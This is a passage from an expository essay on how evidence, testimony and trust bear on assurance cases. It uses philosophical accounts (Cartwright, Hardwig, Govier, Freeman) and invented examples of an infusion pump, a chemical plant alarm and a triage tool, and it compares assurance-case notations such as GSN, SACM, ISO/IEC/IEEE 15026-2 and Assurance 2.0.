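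Cartwright and Hardie also write for a policymaker who is building an argument for their own use and can go to the car park and look at the wall. The reader of an assurance case relies on an argument that someone else built, a difference that neither side discusses. A premise that the author has good grounds for may therefore be unsupported for the reader. This is a good reason to ask for more documents than Cartwright and Hardie do, particularly for things that the author saw and the reader can't see.

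Cartwright and Hardie hold that evidence is always a claim, because only a claim can be a premise. A test report therefore isn't evidence until someone adds an evidential claim, which Burr and Leslie also require. But Cartwright and Hardie don't require a document behind every piece of evidence. The height of a wall is evidence if it plays a part in a good argument, whether or not anybody has written it down.

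### The regress objection

The regress Toulmin noticed also threatens this theory. Cartwright considers the objection that nobody could know that a claim is evidence without first knowing that the other premises are true, and each of those premises needs its own argument.

The reply is that people have to stop somewhere, and in the best case they stop at claims that are well established. If they stop at a claim they can't take for granted, they should be less sure that they have evidence at all. Cartwright borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people reasoning to sailors repairing their boat at sea. The sailors have no dry dock where they could rebuild it from the bottom, so they always have to stand on some planks while they replace others. But unless people set out all their premises, they won't know how weak their argument is.

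This is a reasonable answer to a sceptic, who wants a guarantee that nobody can have, but it is less help to someone writing an assurance case, who wants to know which claims a particular reader will accept without further evidence. It does support marking where the argument stops, as the TEA Platform's labelled assumptions do.

Other objections are that the 2013 version is too strict. If evidence requires a valid argument with true premises, there can't be evidence for a false claim or evidence on both sides of a question. Cartwright accepts both consequences. In everyday speech, people may still talk of evidence on both sides when they mean findings that fit into plausible arguments for each. Reviewers need that looser usage because they have to weigh a good test result against a worrying incident before anyone knows whether the system is safe.

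### Roush's alternative

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush defines evidence in terms of probability in *Tracking Truth* (2005), which Cartwright discusses at length. For e to be evidence for a hypothesis h, Roush requires that e be more likely if h is true than if h is false, so the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, must be greater than 1. The probability of h given e should also be high, at least above 0.5. Ideally, e should itself be probable.

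In an invented case, 80% of new pump designs are accurate. An accurate design passes a certain test 95% of the time and an inaccurate one 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.10, or 9.5. Out of 1,000 designs, 760 accurate ones and 20 inaccurate ones would pass, so a design that passes has about a 97% chance of being accurate. By Roush's standard, passing the test is good evidence that a design is accurate.

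Cartwright objects that most facts don't have objective probabilities. A coin toss has one, but it is doubtful that the success of a nutrition project in Bangladesh does. If the probabilities are instead someone's degrees of belief, they ought to rest on reasons, and people usually ask whether e is evidence for h before deciding how much e should raise their confidence in h. Cartwright also denies that evidence has to be probable. Suppose a coin lands heads only one time in five, and if it does, someone will then toss a two-headed coin. Heads on the first toss is unlikely, but if it happens, it is compelling evidence that the next toss will be heads.

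The objection about where the numbers come from is strong, especially for systems with no track record, but the likelihood ratio still helps explain why a bare statement from an interested author is often such weak evidence. If the triage tool's developers would say that independent experts had checked their data whether or not this had happened, the ratio is close to 1 and the statement should hardly change the reader's confidence. In Cartwright and Hardie's terms, the argument from the statement to the fact needs another premise, that the developers wouldn't say it unless it were true. Trusting reviewers accept that premise, usually without noticing it, but others will ask for the minutes.

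### Well established for which use?

In more recent work Cartwright has turned from evidence to reliability. Cartwright, Hardie and colleagues (2022), in *The tangle of science*, argue that scientific method, rigour and objectivity aren't enough to make science reliable, and that it also depends on a vast network of other scientific products. Cartwright (2024), in *Reliability Trumps Truth*, applies the idea to single claims. Scientists put a finding "on the shelf" for others to use, with an often unwritten label about what it is good for. For example, physicists know not to use Newton's mechanics for objects moving at close to the speed of light. A finding needs a fresh defence when it is put to a new use, but not each time it is put to a standard one.

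So a claim may already be well established for one purpose but not for another. Cartwright gives the example of a trial in which pupils on a reading programme called Abracadabra did better than a comparison group. The trial measured the difference between Abracadabra and whatever the comparison group was using, so a school with similar pupils may gain much less if it already teaches reading well. A hospital should be similarly careful about a report that a triage tool did better than nurses elsewhere, since its own nurses may be better.

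The philosopher Sharon Crasnow goes further and wants people to keep checking a claim against the context that supported it. Cartwright largely agrees but still allows the standard uses without a new check. Cartwright's version is more practical for readers of an assurance case, who don't have time to re-examine the physics of fluids for every pump. But it depends on the reader knowing which uses are standard, and an auditor from another field may not.

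The wording of a result can include some of the label's information. In the first trials of the mRNA vaccines against Covid, people received two doses about three to four weeks apart. A report that the doses were at least three to four weeks apart would be equally true, but a reader might think that the trials supported a longer gap. The UK and Canada did lengthen the gap in 2021, while American regulators refused to, citing a lack of evidence. Cartwright notes that the more precise a claim is, the less its users depend on knowing the work behind it. The same is true of an evidential claim. If the engineers tested the pump at three settings, the case should include that number, because a reader who sees "across the range" may never open the report.

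## A many-author physics experiment and the reasons to take someone's word

Cartwright and Hardie let a premise rest on a reliable expert's word, and Burr and Leslie let a trusting reviewer accept the word of an assurance case's author. Neither pair explains what makes it reasonable to take someone's word. Philosophers call learning something by being told it "testimony", and one of their standard examples is a particle physics paper.

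A 1983 physics paper reported how readily a beam of high-energy light produces charmed particles, which decay almost at once. It was three and a half pages long and had 99 authors. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes the work as William Bugg, a member of the team, explained it. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five groups, which looked through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. It also would not have made sense for one of them to redo everything alone, since Bugg expected a better technique to replace theirs within about three years.

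### Knowing what a colleague knows

Hardwig argues that the authors still know the result, or at least that the team does. Someone who has good reasons to believe that a colleague has good reasons for a claim also has good reasons to believe the claim, even without having the evidence. Hardwig extends this to knowledge, so that someone who knows that a colleague knows something knows it too. Anyone who rejects this has to say that nobody knows large parts of modern science, and that people become less rational as their society learns more, because each of them can check a smaller share of what they believe. Hardwig leaves readers to choose between two conclusions. Either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the 99 authors know the result together although none of them knows it alone.

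Kappel (2014) points out in *Believing on Trust* that the step from "B knows that A knows it" to "B knows it" is hardly controversial. Nobody can know something false, so B can infer that the claim is true. The main objection is that it is unclear how B could know that A knows. An author in Tennessee couldn't go through all the photographs that the West Coast group measured, and may hardly have known the 40 physicists and technicians who worked on them. According to Kappel, the philosophers Jonathan Adler and Alvin Goldman think Hardwig is too pessimistic here, since scientists may have good evidence of each other's reliability.

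Kappel answers that B can know the result without such evidence, provided that A is trustworthy and that B trusts selectively and would stop trusting A if there were strong signs of trouble. This may explain how the physicists know their result. It is less helpful to the reader of an assurance case, who must decide whether to trust the author before finding out whether the author is trustworthy.

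In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) denies that scientists need to trust each other. In Machery's sense, trusting a colleague's report means assuming that the colleague has good reasons for it, while relying on it means assuming only that the colleague is able to get such things right and is trying to. A lost hiker who gets unsure directions from a stranger will follow them, but will ask again on meeting someone else. A reviewer can likewise carry on with the rest of the case when a claim is unsupported, and ask a second person about the claim later.

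One of Machery's examples shows a limit of this advice. A senior scientist stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after some exciting early results, and later discovered that the colleague had made up the data. Looking at the data might have protected her, but reliance alone would not have, because relying on a speaker still means assuming that they are trying to tell the truth.

Hardwig also denies that B's reasons are evidence for the claim. Learning that A has evidence gives B a reason to believe the claim but doesn't strengthen the case for it. This conflicts with treating an author's word as evidence with a likelihood ratio, but the disagreement is largely about whose evidence we are counting. Hardwig's more useful point is that a chain of people taking each other's word must end with someone who has the evidence. The pump manufacturer's safety manager may cite the engineering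 department for the alarm's reliability, and the engineers may cite the alarm's supplier. If the supplier never tested the alarm, all three can be sincere without any evidence for the claim.

### Trust by default, or only with grounds

If a friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, you have good reason to believe it. It is less clear whether you do when a stranger tells you the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses these cases to introduce the two main views.

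On one view, which goes back to David Hume, you need positive grounds for thinking a speaker reliable before you take their word, and those grounds can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Some of its defenders want grounds for thinking that people in general tell the truth, but nobody has time to check enough history, medicine and biology to establish that. Others want grounds for trusting this speaker on this occasion. Those are easier to get, but requiring them would mean that a three-year-old can't learn anything from a parent's word, and that a visitor to an unfamiliar city has little reason to believe a passer-by who gives directions to the hotel.

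On the other view, which goes back to Thomas Reid, you may believe what people tell you unless you have a reason to doubt it. Critics say that this makes people gullible, since it seems to let you believe an anonymous blogger just because you know nothing against them. One compromise is that adults need positive grounds for believing what they are told, but small children don't.

The choice matters less for assurance cases than one might expect. Hardwig thinks laypeople should normally defer to experts, but allows them to refuse if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. The pump's manufacturer has an interest in the sale, so even a reader who trusts people by default has some reason for doubt and needs something to offset it. Govier (1987), in *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, argues that remarks about a speaker's motives are relevant when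 the audience has little to go on except the speaker's word, although logicians used to treat such remarks as a fallacy. A reviewer can therefore fairly ask whether the engineers' bonuses depended on the launch date.

The two views still differ on claims the author gains nothing by making, such as the date of a meeting. A reader who trusts by default can accept the date at once, while one who wants positive grounds might first check whether the author's other dates have been right.

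Meeting the author in person may not help a reviewer much in judging whether a claim is true. Some philosophers cite social psychology research as showing that people are not very good at telling when a particular statement is false, though others read the research differently. If the first reading is right, a reviewer who is impressed by the engineers in an interview has learned little about the pump.

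### Honest people can be wrong

Kappel calls a person trustworthy on a subject if they are competent (they usually get questions about it right) and sincere (they report what they believe). A person can have one quality without the other. The junior scientist in Machery's example may have been competent without being sincere. An engineer who records every reading of a pump's flow from a faulty meter is sincere, but the figures are wrong.

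This helps with a puzzle in Burr and Leslie's article, which doesn't say whether the internal red team or the external auditor is the trusting reader. After years of working with the developers, the red team may be sure of their honesty but also know that two tired people wrote the test software in a weekend. An auditor may have certificates showing that the laboratory is competent but no way of knowing whether the company left out the bad results. Financial auditors have rules about how far they may take management's word.

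Someone who doubts the developers' honesty needs records that the developers could not easily have altered, such as logs held by another organisation, while someone who doubts their competence needs a description of the method or the chance to repeat the test. A signed statement may discourage lying, because the signer has more to lose, but it doesn't prevent errors caused by a faulty meter.

Hardwig notes that dishonesty matters less among peers, who can test an argument themselves and will catch the liar. This applies to a red team with access to the data, provided its members are willing to object. In *Designing Premises*, Goodwin (2002) studied the US congressional debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which members often quoted letters from their constituents. In roughly 900 pages of transcript, Goodwin found no case of a colleague disputing such a letter. The colleagues were probably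 being courteous, so their silence is not evidence that the letters were right. A red team that never questions the chief engineer's claims may be showing the same courtesy.

### Rules for accepting a premise without support

Argumentation theorists study how people argue in practice, and several have proposed rules for when a premise can do without support. The philosopher Trudy Govier's textbook gives a list, which Allen (2013), in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*, quotes in full. A premise is acceptable if any one of these holds:

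- A good argument within the case supports it.
- Someone has supported it elsewhere, and the author says so.
- Reasoning alone shows that it is true.
- It is common knowledge.
- Appropriate testimony supports it.
- An appropriate appeal to authority supports it.

Readers can also accept a premise provisionally, but then the conclusion is provisional too. Govier's list overlaps with Cartwright and Hardie's four kinds of self-standing premise, but she is more exact about testimony. She requires that the claim be plausible, the source reliable, and the content restricted to what the speaker experienced.

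The last condition separates two statements that the developers of the hospital triage tool might make. "We met the experts on two afternoons" reports an experience, but "Their advice left little bias in the data" doesn't, because nobody can experience the absence of bias. Courts make a similar distinction. Goodwin describes an emergency dispatcher who had told police, years before the trial of O. J. Simpson, that a woman was being beaten. In court, the lawyer's questions reduced this to what the dispatcher had heard on the telephone, which was a woman screaming and a noise like someone being hit. An author who wants a reader to accept a bare statement can likewise reduce it to what the author experienced, and will often find that the rest of the claim needs an artefact.

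One of Govier's conditions for accepting an appeal to authority is that the experts in the field agree. This is easy to satisfy for the flow of liquids through tubes but much harder for a new kind of AI system.

Allen thinks these conditions should be relative to the audience, so the reader must have reason to believe that the testimony is appropriate. A source's reliability doesn't help a reader who has never heard of the source. But the conditions don't include what the reader stands to lose. Govier's 1987 chapter leaves some room for this by letting the certainty required for a conclusion vary with context. A hospital and a regulator with the same information could then accept the same premises, while the regulator required a stronger argument from those premises to the conclusion.

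James Freeman's rule for accepting a claim starts from presumption and takes the stakes into account. *Acceptable Premises*, a review of Freeman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that there is a presumption for a claim when the other side must either concede it or make a case against it. A speaker's word can create a presumption if the reader knows of nothing that casts doubt on the speaker's competence or integrity. But Freeman (2002), in *The Pragmatic Dimension Of Premise Acceptability*, adds a condition from the philosopher D. S. Clarke. The reader may accept the claim only if getting more evidence would be a greater burden than the expected harm of acting on the claim and being wrong. A glance is enough to identify a pencil as yours, but identifying a Stradivarius violin calls for a much closer look if someone may go to prison for stealing it.

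Clarke measures how bad an outcome is by how strongly a person wants to avoid it. Freeman objects that a claim would then be acceptable to someone simply because they didn't care about the consequences. Freeman instead counts the harm itself, whoever suffers it. This correction matters for assurance cases because a failure of the pump's alarm may kill the patient but doesn't harm the reviewer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, Annis (1978), in *A Contextualist Theory of Epistemic Justification*, thinks a person is justified in a belief only if they can meet certain objections that express real doubts, and it matters who raises them. An ordinary person who is asked what causes polio can say that it is a virus and that a newspaper reported the scientist Jonas Salk as saying so, but that answer would fail in an examination for a medical degree.

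In Annis's account, stakes matter indirectly, through the role of the person asking. A nurse being shown the pump may be satisfied to hear that the engineers tested the alarm, but a regulator's engineer can ask how they blocked the tube and expect an answer. This fits how people review assurance cases, but it makes justification depend on who is present to object. If the experts who planned the Bangladesh nutrition project all assumed that mothers controlled the food, none of them would have raised the objection that mattered. *Epistemic Contextualism and the Context of an Argument*, a 2005 conference paper, concludes that theories of this kind are not a promising way to explain how strong an argument is.

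### Why more disclosure may not help

In the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill argued against relying on publishing more information to give readers grounds for trust. Burr and Leslie take the idea of actively questioning a case from her. O'Neill's aim is well-placed trust, which means trusting the people who deserve it and refusing to trust the others. To do that, people need to be able to ask questions, follow up the answers and judge what they hear. Publishing more information doesn't give them these abilities. It can bury the important facts, and authors who know that everyone will read their words may write more evasively.

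Suppose one pump manufacturer puts 4,000 pages of test logs on its website. Another publishes nothing, but lets the reviewer pick ten pumps from the warehouse and watch the engineers test them. The second manufacturer probably gives the reviewer better grounds for trust, even though it provides far fewer pages. The logs are still useful if someone competent reviews them and readers can find out what that person concluded. O'Neill's argument counts much more strongly against disclosure that replaces checking than against disclosure that makes checking possible.

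### When is it worth checking?

This invented example combines the speaker's reliability with Freeman's point about cost. A hospital is considering the infusion pump and wants to know whether the alarm sounds within 30 seconds when a tube is blocked. Based on its experience of similar pumps, it puts the probability at 0.7. Accepting the claim when it is false would cost 1,000, in whatever units the hospital uses, and a decisive check of the test report would cost 50.

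The hospital might hear the claim from a test engineer or from a sales manager. The engineer would say that the alarm meets the limit with probability 0.95 if it does and 0.10 if it doesn't. For the sales manager, the figures are 0.98 and 0.70. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is true once the engineer has made it:

> (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10) = 0.665 / 0.695 ≈ 0.96

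The same calculation for the sales manager gives 0.686 / 0.896, or about 0.77. The expected loss from accepting the claim is the probability that it is false times 1,000.

| | Test engineer | Sales manager |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is true | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Expected cost of accepting it | 43 | 234 |
| Cost of checking | 50 | 50 |
| What the hospital should do | Accept the claim | Ask for the test report |

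The engineer's claim only just passes. If the hospital had begun with a probability below two thirds, it should have asked the engineer for the report too. A regulator deciding for the whole country might lose 10,000 from a mistake, so its expected loss from accepting the engineer's word would be about 430. The regulator should therefore check the claim, even though the hospital can reasonably accept it on the same engineer's word.

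The figure of 0.10 could reflect a problem with either competence or honesty. An honest engineer's equipment might miss one slow alarm in ten, or an engineer with perfect equipment might lie about one in ten. The hospital's decision is the same either way, but better equipment would help only with the honest engineer.

A speaker's omissions can also be informative. The sales manager almost always says that the alarm is fast enough. If the hospital asks and the manager avoids the question, the probability that it is fast enough falls from 0.7 to about 0.13. Reviewers may therefore learn more from a claim that a keen author leaves out than from most of the claims the author makes.

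### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows how often a particular sales manager would make a false claim. Freeman replies that people estimate such things roughly in daily life and manage well enough. Rough estimates are adequate for comparing 234 with 50, but they can't separate 43 from 50. The example also assumes that the hospital avoids the whole loss if the check finds a problem, and that the check is always right. A test report that might be wrong is worth less.

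The calculation holds the speaker's reliability fixed, but in life a surprising claim can change our opinion of the person who makes it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* is named for this two-way influence. If the sales manager said the alarm had never failed in ten million hours of use, the hospital might start to doubt the manager's other statements too.

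Assurance cases also contain many claims, often from the same people, so a single fault such as a bad meter can make several of them false. The hospital can therefore learn something about the claims it doesn't check from one that it does, so the calculation understates the value of a check.

Finally, the probabilities may depend on whether anyone checks. An engineer whose word the hospital always accepts has less reason to repeat a doubtful test, and a dishonest one has less fear of being caught. The 0.10 could rise over the years without the hospital noticing. Checking a few claims at random, even ones the hospital would accept based on the calculation, makes this less likely, because the engineer can't tell in advance which claims the hospital will check.

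## How assurance-case standards record a claim without evidence

A reviewer who means to check only a few claims must first find the ones with no evidence behind them. How easy that is depends on how the author recorded them. Several published schemes for writing assurance cases have a symbol or label for an unsupported claim. To compare them, take one claim from an invented chemical plant, where an alarm sounds if the pressure in a tank gets too high:

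> Operators respond to the alarm within ten seconds.

The author might have a log of 40 drills to support this, or might simply believe it.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw an assurance case as a diagram. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Toulmin's work on arguments heavily influenced it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation, publishes the current definitions in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

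The claim about the operators is a "goal" and goes in a rectangle. An author who has the log draws a circle below the rectangle, called a "solution", and writes only a noun phrase in it, such as "Log of alarm drills, March", which makes no claim. The arrow between the two shapes stands for a strong claim, that the evidence "is sufficient to establish the truth of the claim". The basic notation does not require the author to state what the log shows. A careful author does so by adding another goal between the rectangle and the circle, for example "In all 40 drills, the operator responded within ten seconds", which is an evidential claim.

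An author without the log can choose between two symbols:

- An oval with the letter A is an assumption, which SCSC defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".
- A rectangle with a hollow diamond under it is an undeveloped goal, a claim that the author has deliberately left without an argument for now.

A third symbol, an oval with the letter J, represents a justification, which gives the author's reason for including a claim or wording it a certain way. "The tank can burst after thirty seconds" could be a justification for choosing ten seconds as the limit, but the claim that operators meet the limit doesn't belong in a justification.

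An author can add evidence later to a claim marked with a diamond, but not to one marked as an assumption with an A. Support arrows may start only from goals and descriptions of reasoning steps, so an author who obtains the log after drawing an assumption must turn it into a goal before attaching the log.

An assumption also covers the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, and the author needn't repeat it. In a large case, someone reading page 40 may not realise that everything there depends on the operators being quick. SCSC gives "All credible hazards have been identified" as an example of an assumption. If that is false, an argument that deals with the hazards one by one can fail completely. The notation uses the same oval for a trivial assumption and for one on which the entire case depends, so a reviewer can't tell from the symbol which assumptions to check.

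### The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

Programs for drawing assurance cases used to store them in incompatible formats. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body that sets software standards, therefore defined a common format, the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM). In SACM, every claim has one of six labels.

| Label | What it would mean for the claim about the operators |
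|---|---|
| asserted | The author states it, and the reader can expect support for it. This is the default. |
| needsSupport | The author has yet to provide the support. |
| assumed | The author declares it true and offers no support. |
| axiomatic | The author declares it true in a way that needs no support. |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counterargument has overturned it. |
| asCited | It repeats a claim made elsewhere and takes that claim's label. |

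These labels date from version 2.0 (March 2018). OMG kept them in version 2.3, the current formal version, and published a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026.

Because "asserted" is the default label, a claim keeps it even if the author forgets to attach the log. Someone who reads only the labels can't distinguish that claim from one with ten reports behind it, but a program can find it by searching for asserted claims with no links to evidence.

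"Axiomatic" is close to what Cartwright and Hardie call self-evident. The claim about the operators isn't self-evident, for the same reason that the earlier claim about nurses and alarms isn't. But an author can still label it axiomatic, and OMG leaves it to others to judge whether an argument is good.

Translating a claim from GSN to SACM can make it look more certain than it was. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* maps a GSN assumption to an assumed claim, an undeveloped goal to a claim that needs support, and a justification to an axiomatic claim. But one of SCSC's examples of a justification is that an industry standard permits a certain method, and a reader could check the standard and find that it doesn't. After translation, that claim is labelled as needing no further argument.

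SACM's treatment of documents is more useful. A reference in the argument points to a separate record of the artefact, which can include its version, its date, and the people and techniques that produced it. The author asserts the link from the artefact to the claim, so a reader can dispute that link without disputing the artefact. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), Wei, Kelly and colleagues, who were among the main contributors to SACM, list this tracing of evidence to artefacts as a feature that earlier notations lacked.

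An author can also record an artefact that doesn't exist yet. OMG describes a supplier and a certifier who agree in advance what the supplier must provide, such as a log of hazards. The supplier enters a placeholder for the log and later replaces it with the log itself. This partly solves the problem that Burr and Leslie left to developers, who have to write a case before they know what the reviewer will demand. The plant's owner could ask the regulator at the start whether the claim about the operators needs a drill log.

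Neither scheme has a label for Burr and Leslie's other exemption, a claim that a reader accepts because they trust the author. Labelling the claim an assumption records the author's declaration, not the reader's acceptance. SACM comes closest because it lets an author attach a second claim about how much confidence the first deserves, but this second claim records the author's confidence unless a reviewer writes it.

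### ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2

The international standard for the structure of assurance cases is stricter about what can stand at the bottom. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) defines an assurance case as resting on "tangible evidence", and requires four things in each item of evidence. For the drill log, they might be:

1. The artefact itself, the log of 40 drills.
2. Its scope: day-shift operators at this plant.
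3. Its uncertainty, including the credibility of its source: the shift supervisor timed the drills with a stopwatch.
4. Its assumptions: operators behave in a drill as they would in an emergency.

Writing these down makes the gaps easier to see. The second field leaves out the night shift, and the third shows that the timekeeper may have wanted the shift to do well.

Without the log, the author can treat the claim about the operators as a "basic assumption" only if the industry already relies on it. Basic assumptions are shared by the assurance cases in a particular field, much like axioms in mathematics, so one plant's author can't create one alone. If the industry doesn't already rely on the claim, the author can use a placeholder argument, but a case with a placeholder in its main argument is incomplete.

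Artefacts can include laws, standards and scientific documents on established theory, so an author can cite a source for a well-established claim. For most authors, this is hardly more work than recording an assumption, and it gives readers who doubt the claim a source to check. ISO/IEC/IEEE also expects cases for different audiences to differ, even when they are about the same system. But it sets no requirements for the quality of a case's contents, so even a worthless log would satisfy the format if all four fields were filled in.

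| Scheme | With the drill log | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GSN | Goal with a solution | Assumption or undeveloped goal |
| SACM | Asserted claim linked to an artefact | "Assumed" or "needsSupport" |
| 15026-2 | Claim supported by a four-part evidence item | Basic assumption, if the field shares it; otherwise the case is incomplete |

### From the log to a useful claim

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 requires every step from lower claims to a higher one to be deductive, as Rushby had urged before. Each branch of the argument has to end in evidence, a labelled assumption, a separate supporting case or a doubt that the author has openly accepted.

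In Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, evidence enters the argument in two steps. The first leads from the artefact to a claim about "something measured", which is what earlier sections called an evidential claim. The second leads from there to a claim about "something useful", usually by citing a theory that explains why the measurement matters. For the plant:

The artefact is the log of 40 drills. The measured claim is that an operator pressed the "acknowledge" button within ten seconds in all 40 entries. The useful claim is that operators respond to the alarm within ten seconds.

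The theory linking the last two serves as Toulmin's warrant, and it is weak here because pressing the button silences the alarm but doesn't lower the pressure in the tank. An author who had drawn a single arrow from the log to the useful claim might not have noticed this weakness.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and had counted the bullet holes in those that came back. There were 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed the armour, because planes hit badly there had not returned to be counted. The count was an accurate measure of damage to the returning planes, but the Air Force needed a claim about which damage a plane could survive.

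The plant's log could have the same fault. If the computer makes an entry only when someone presses the button, it doesn't record an alarm that nobody notices. There may have been 50 drills, with 40 quick responses and ten failures that the log omits.

Some reasoning steps also need what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim, which states the condition that makes the step deductive. If an argument deals with hazards one by one, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete. SCSC uses this same statement to illustrate an assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting it with evidence that a team diligently used an accepted method of hazard analysis, but also allow authors to leave it as an explicit assumption. Providing evidence is clearly better here because so much depends on the claim.

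### How much a document is worth

A reader may be confident in a claim after seeing the log only because they were confident before. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which express how much the evidence itself contributes to confidence. One measure, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, divides the claim's probability given the evidence by its probability without it, then takes the logarithm. If an expert moves from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9), the measure is log₁₀(0.9/0.5), or about 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". They would then ask the expert how likely this evidence would be if the claim were false.

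That question leads to a measure that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the same ratio that Roush uses to define evidence. A related measure is easier to read because it always lies between −1 and 1. Let a be the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and b its probability if the claim is false:

> score = (a − b) / (a + b)

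Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false scores 0. Suppose a plant tests its operators with unannounced drills at night, which quick operators would pass with probability 0.90 and slow ones with probability 0.30. If the plant announced the drills beforehand, slow operators would be waiting by the button and would pass with probability 0.85. The table compares the logs from these two kinds of drill with the bare statements about the infusion pump's alarm in the previous section's example.

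| Evidence | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of unannounced drills | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Log of announced drills | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Test engineer's word about the pump | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Sales manager's word about the pump | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

A reader who initially thought the operators equally likely to be quick or slow would be 75% sure they were quick after seeing the log of unannounced drills, but only 51% sure after seeing the log of announced ones. The second log is a real document with accurate figures, but it is very weak evidence. On these invented numbers, even the sales manager's unsupported word supports a claim more strongly.

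But the score leaves out an advantage of documents. A reader who opens the log may find that the plant announced the drills, and can then give the log less weight. A bare statement gives the reader much less information for estimating b.

More documents of the same kind add little. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but expected if the claim is also true. For example, a reader might be 75% sure of the claim after the unannounced drills. Another month of drills would probably go well even if operators were slow in real emergencies, so the probability of good results might be 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. Good results would then raise the reader's confidence only to 77%. For records of real alarms, the probabilities might be 0.80 and 0.20, and good results would raise confidence to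 92%.

Some claims would take too long to establish by testing alone. A critical failure in an airliner's software should occur less than about once in a billion hours of flight. If software has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. Testing alone would therefore take at least a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. If other evidence has already made the developers 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction about ten times as long as the test. Records of how the team designed and checked the software can therefore justify confidence that testing alone could not.

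Sceptics doubt that people can estimate such probabilities. In one experiment, psychologists described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, though the first can't be more probable than the second. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a newer interpretation, that people were judging how well the description supported each claim, and the description does support "feminist". This interpretation only partly justifies their answer. A reviewer who judges claims the same way could accept "operators hear the alarm and respond within ten seconds" because of an excellent log of response times, when nobody has tested whether operators can hear the alarm over the machinery. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want support for each part of a combined claim.

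Instead of giving exact numbers, experts can choose from words such as "confident" and "surprised", or just think informally about the questions behind the measures. For most reviewers, the most valuable part of the exercise is probably asking whether the log would have looked the same if the operators had been slow.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

Assurance-case authors tend to look for support for what they already believe. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) therefore recommends that they search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. An example is "Operators may press the button without acting." The author attaches this defeater to the step from the measured claim to the useful one, investigates it, and records the answer so that reviewers needn't raise the doubt again.

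Bloomfield and Rushby say that an assurance case should be indefeasible. Some doubts may remain, but the author must have looked hard enough to be confident that none of them would change the decision. Missing parts are tolerable while the author is still building the case, but Bloomfield and Rushby call them "catastrophic" in a final evaluation.

Developers record a doubt they can't settle as a residual doubt. For example, a system may tolerate two faults, with good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission. Three faults could still occur, so the developers estimate how likely that is and how much harm it would do, then decide whether they can accept the risk. At the plant, two alarms might sound at once, and the author may have no data on how operators would cope. Recording this as a residual doubt is more informative than writing "assumption: only one alarm sounds at a time",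 because the author also has to consider what happens if two sound together.

Bloomfield and Rushby's software, Clarissa, treats every reasoning step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater (a recorded objection). A case that nobody has read closely can therefore look the same as one that survived a hostile review. However, Bloomfield and Rushby also expect evaluators to finish by writing down how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided. That statement would give later readers better grounds for trust than an absence of objections.

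### Putting a number on the whole case

Many researchers have tried to combine the confidence in each part of a case into one figure for the top claim. In 2017 Graydon and Holloway published a test of 12 such proposals. Five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other), five used other mathematical theories of evidence, and two used different methods. Graydon and Holloway altered the proposals' own examples and found that all 12 methods could produce implausible results, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

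Averaging the scores of claims can hide missing evidence. This method is deliberately crude and is not one of the 12, but it illustrates the problem. Suppose a case needs five claims. Four have good evidence and score 0.95 each, while the claim about the operators has none and scores a neutral 0.5. The average is 0.86. If the author adds fifteen more claims at 0.95, the average rises to about 0.93, although nobody has learned anything about the operators and the plant may be no safer.

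Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods fail because they combine two tasks, measuring confidence and checking that the argument is coherent. They would check the argument first, by logic and human judgement, and calculate a probability only if it passes. A claim that simply lacks evidence would then stop the calculation. This reply is sensible, but as of the 2025 revision of their paper they had not yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples. An author can also get the claim about the operators past the structural check by labelling it an assumption, and then only a human reviewer can object.

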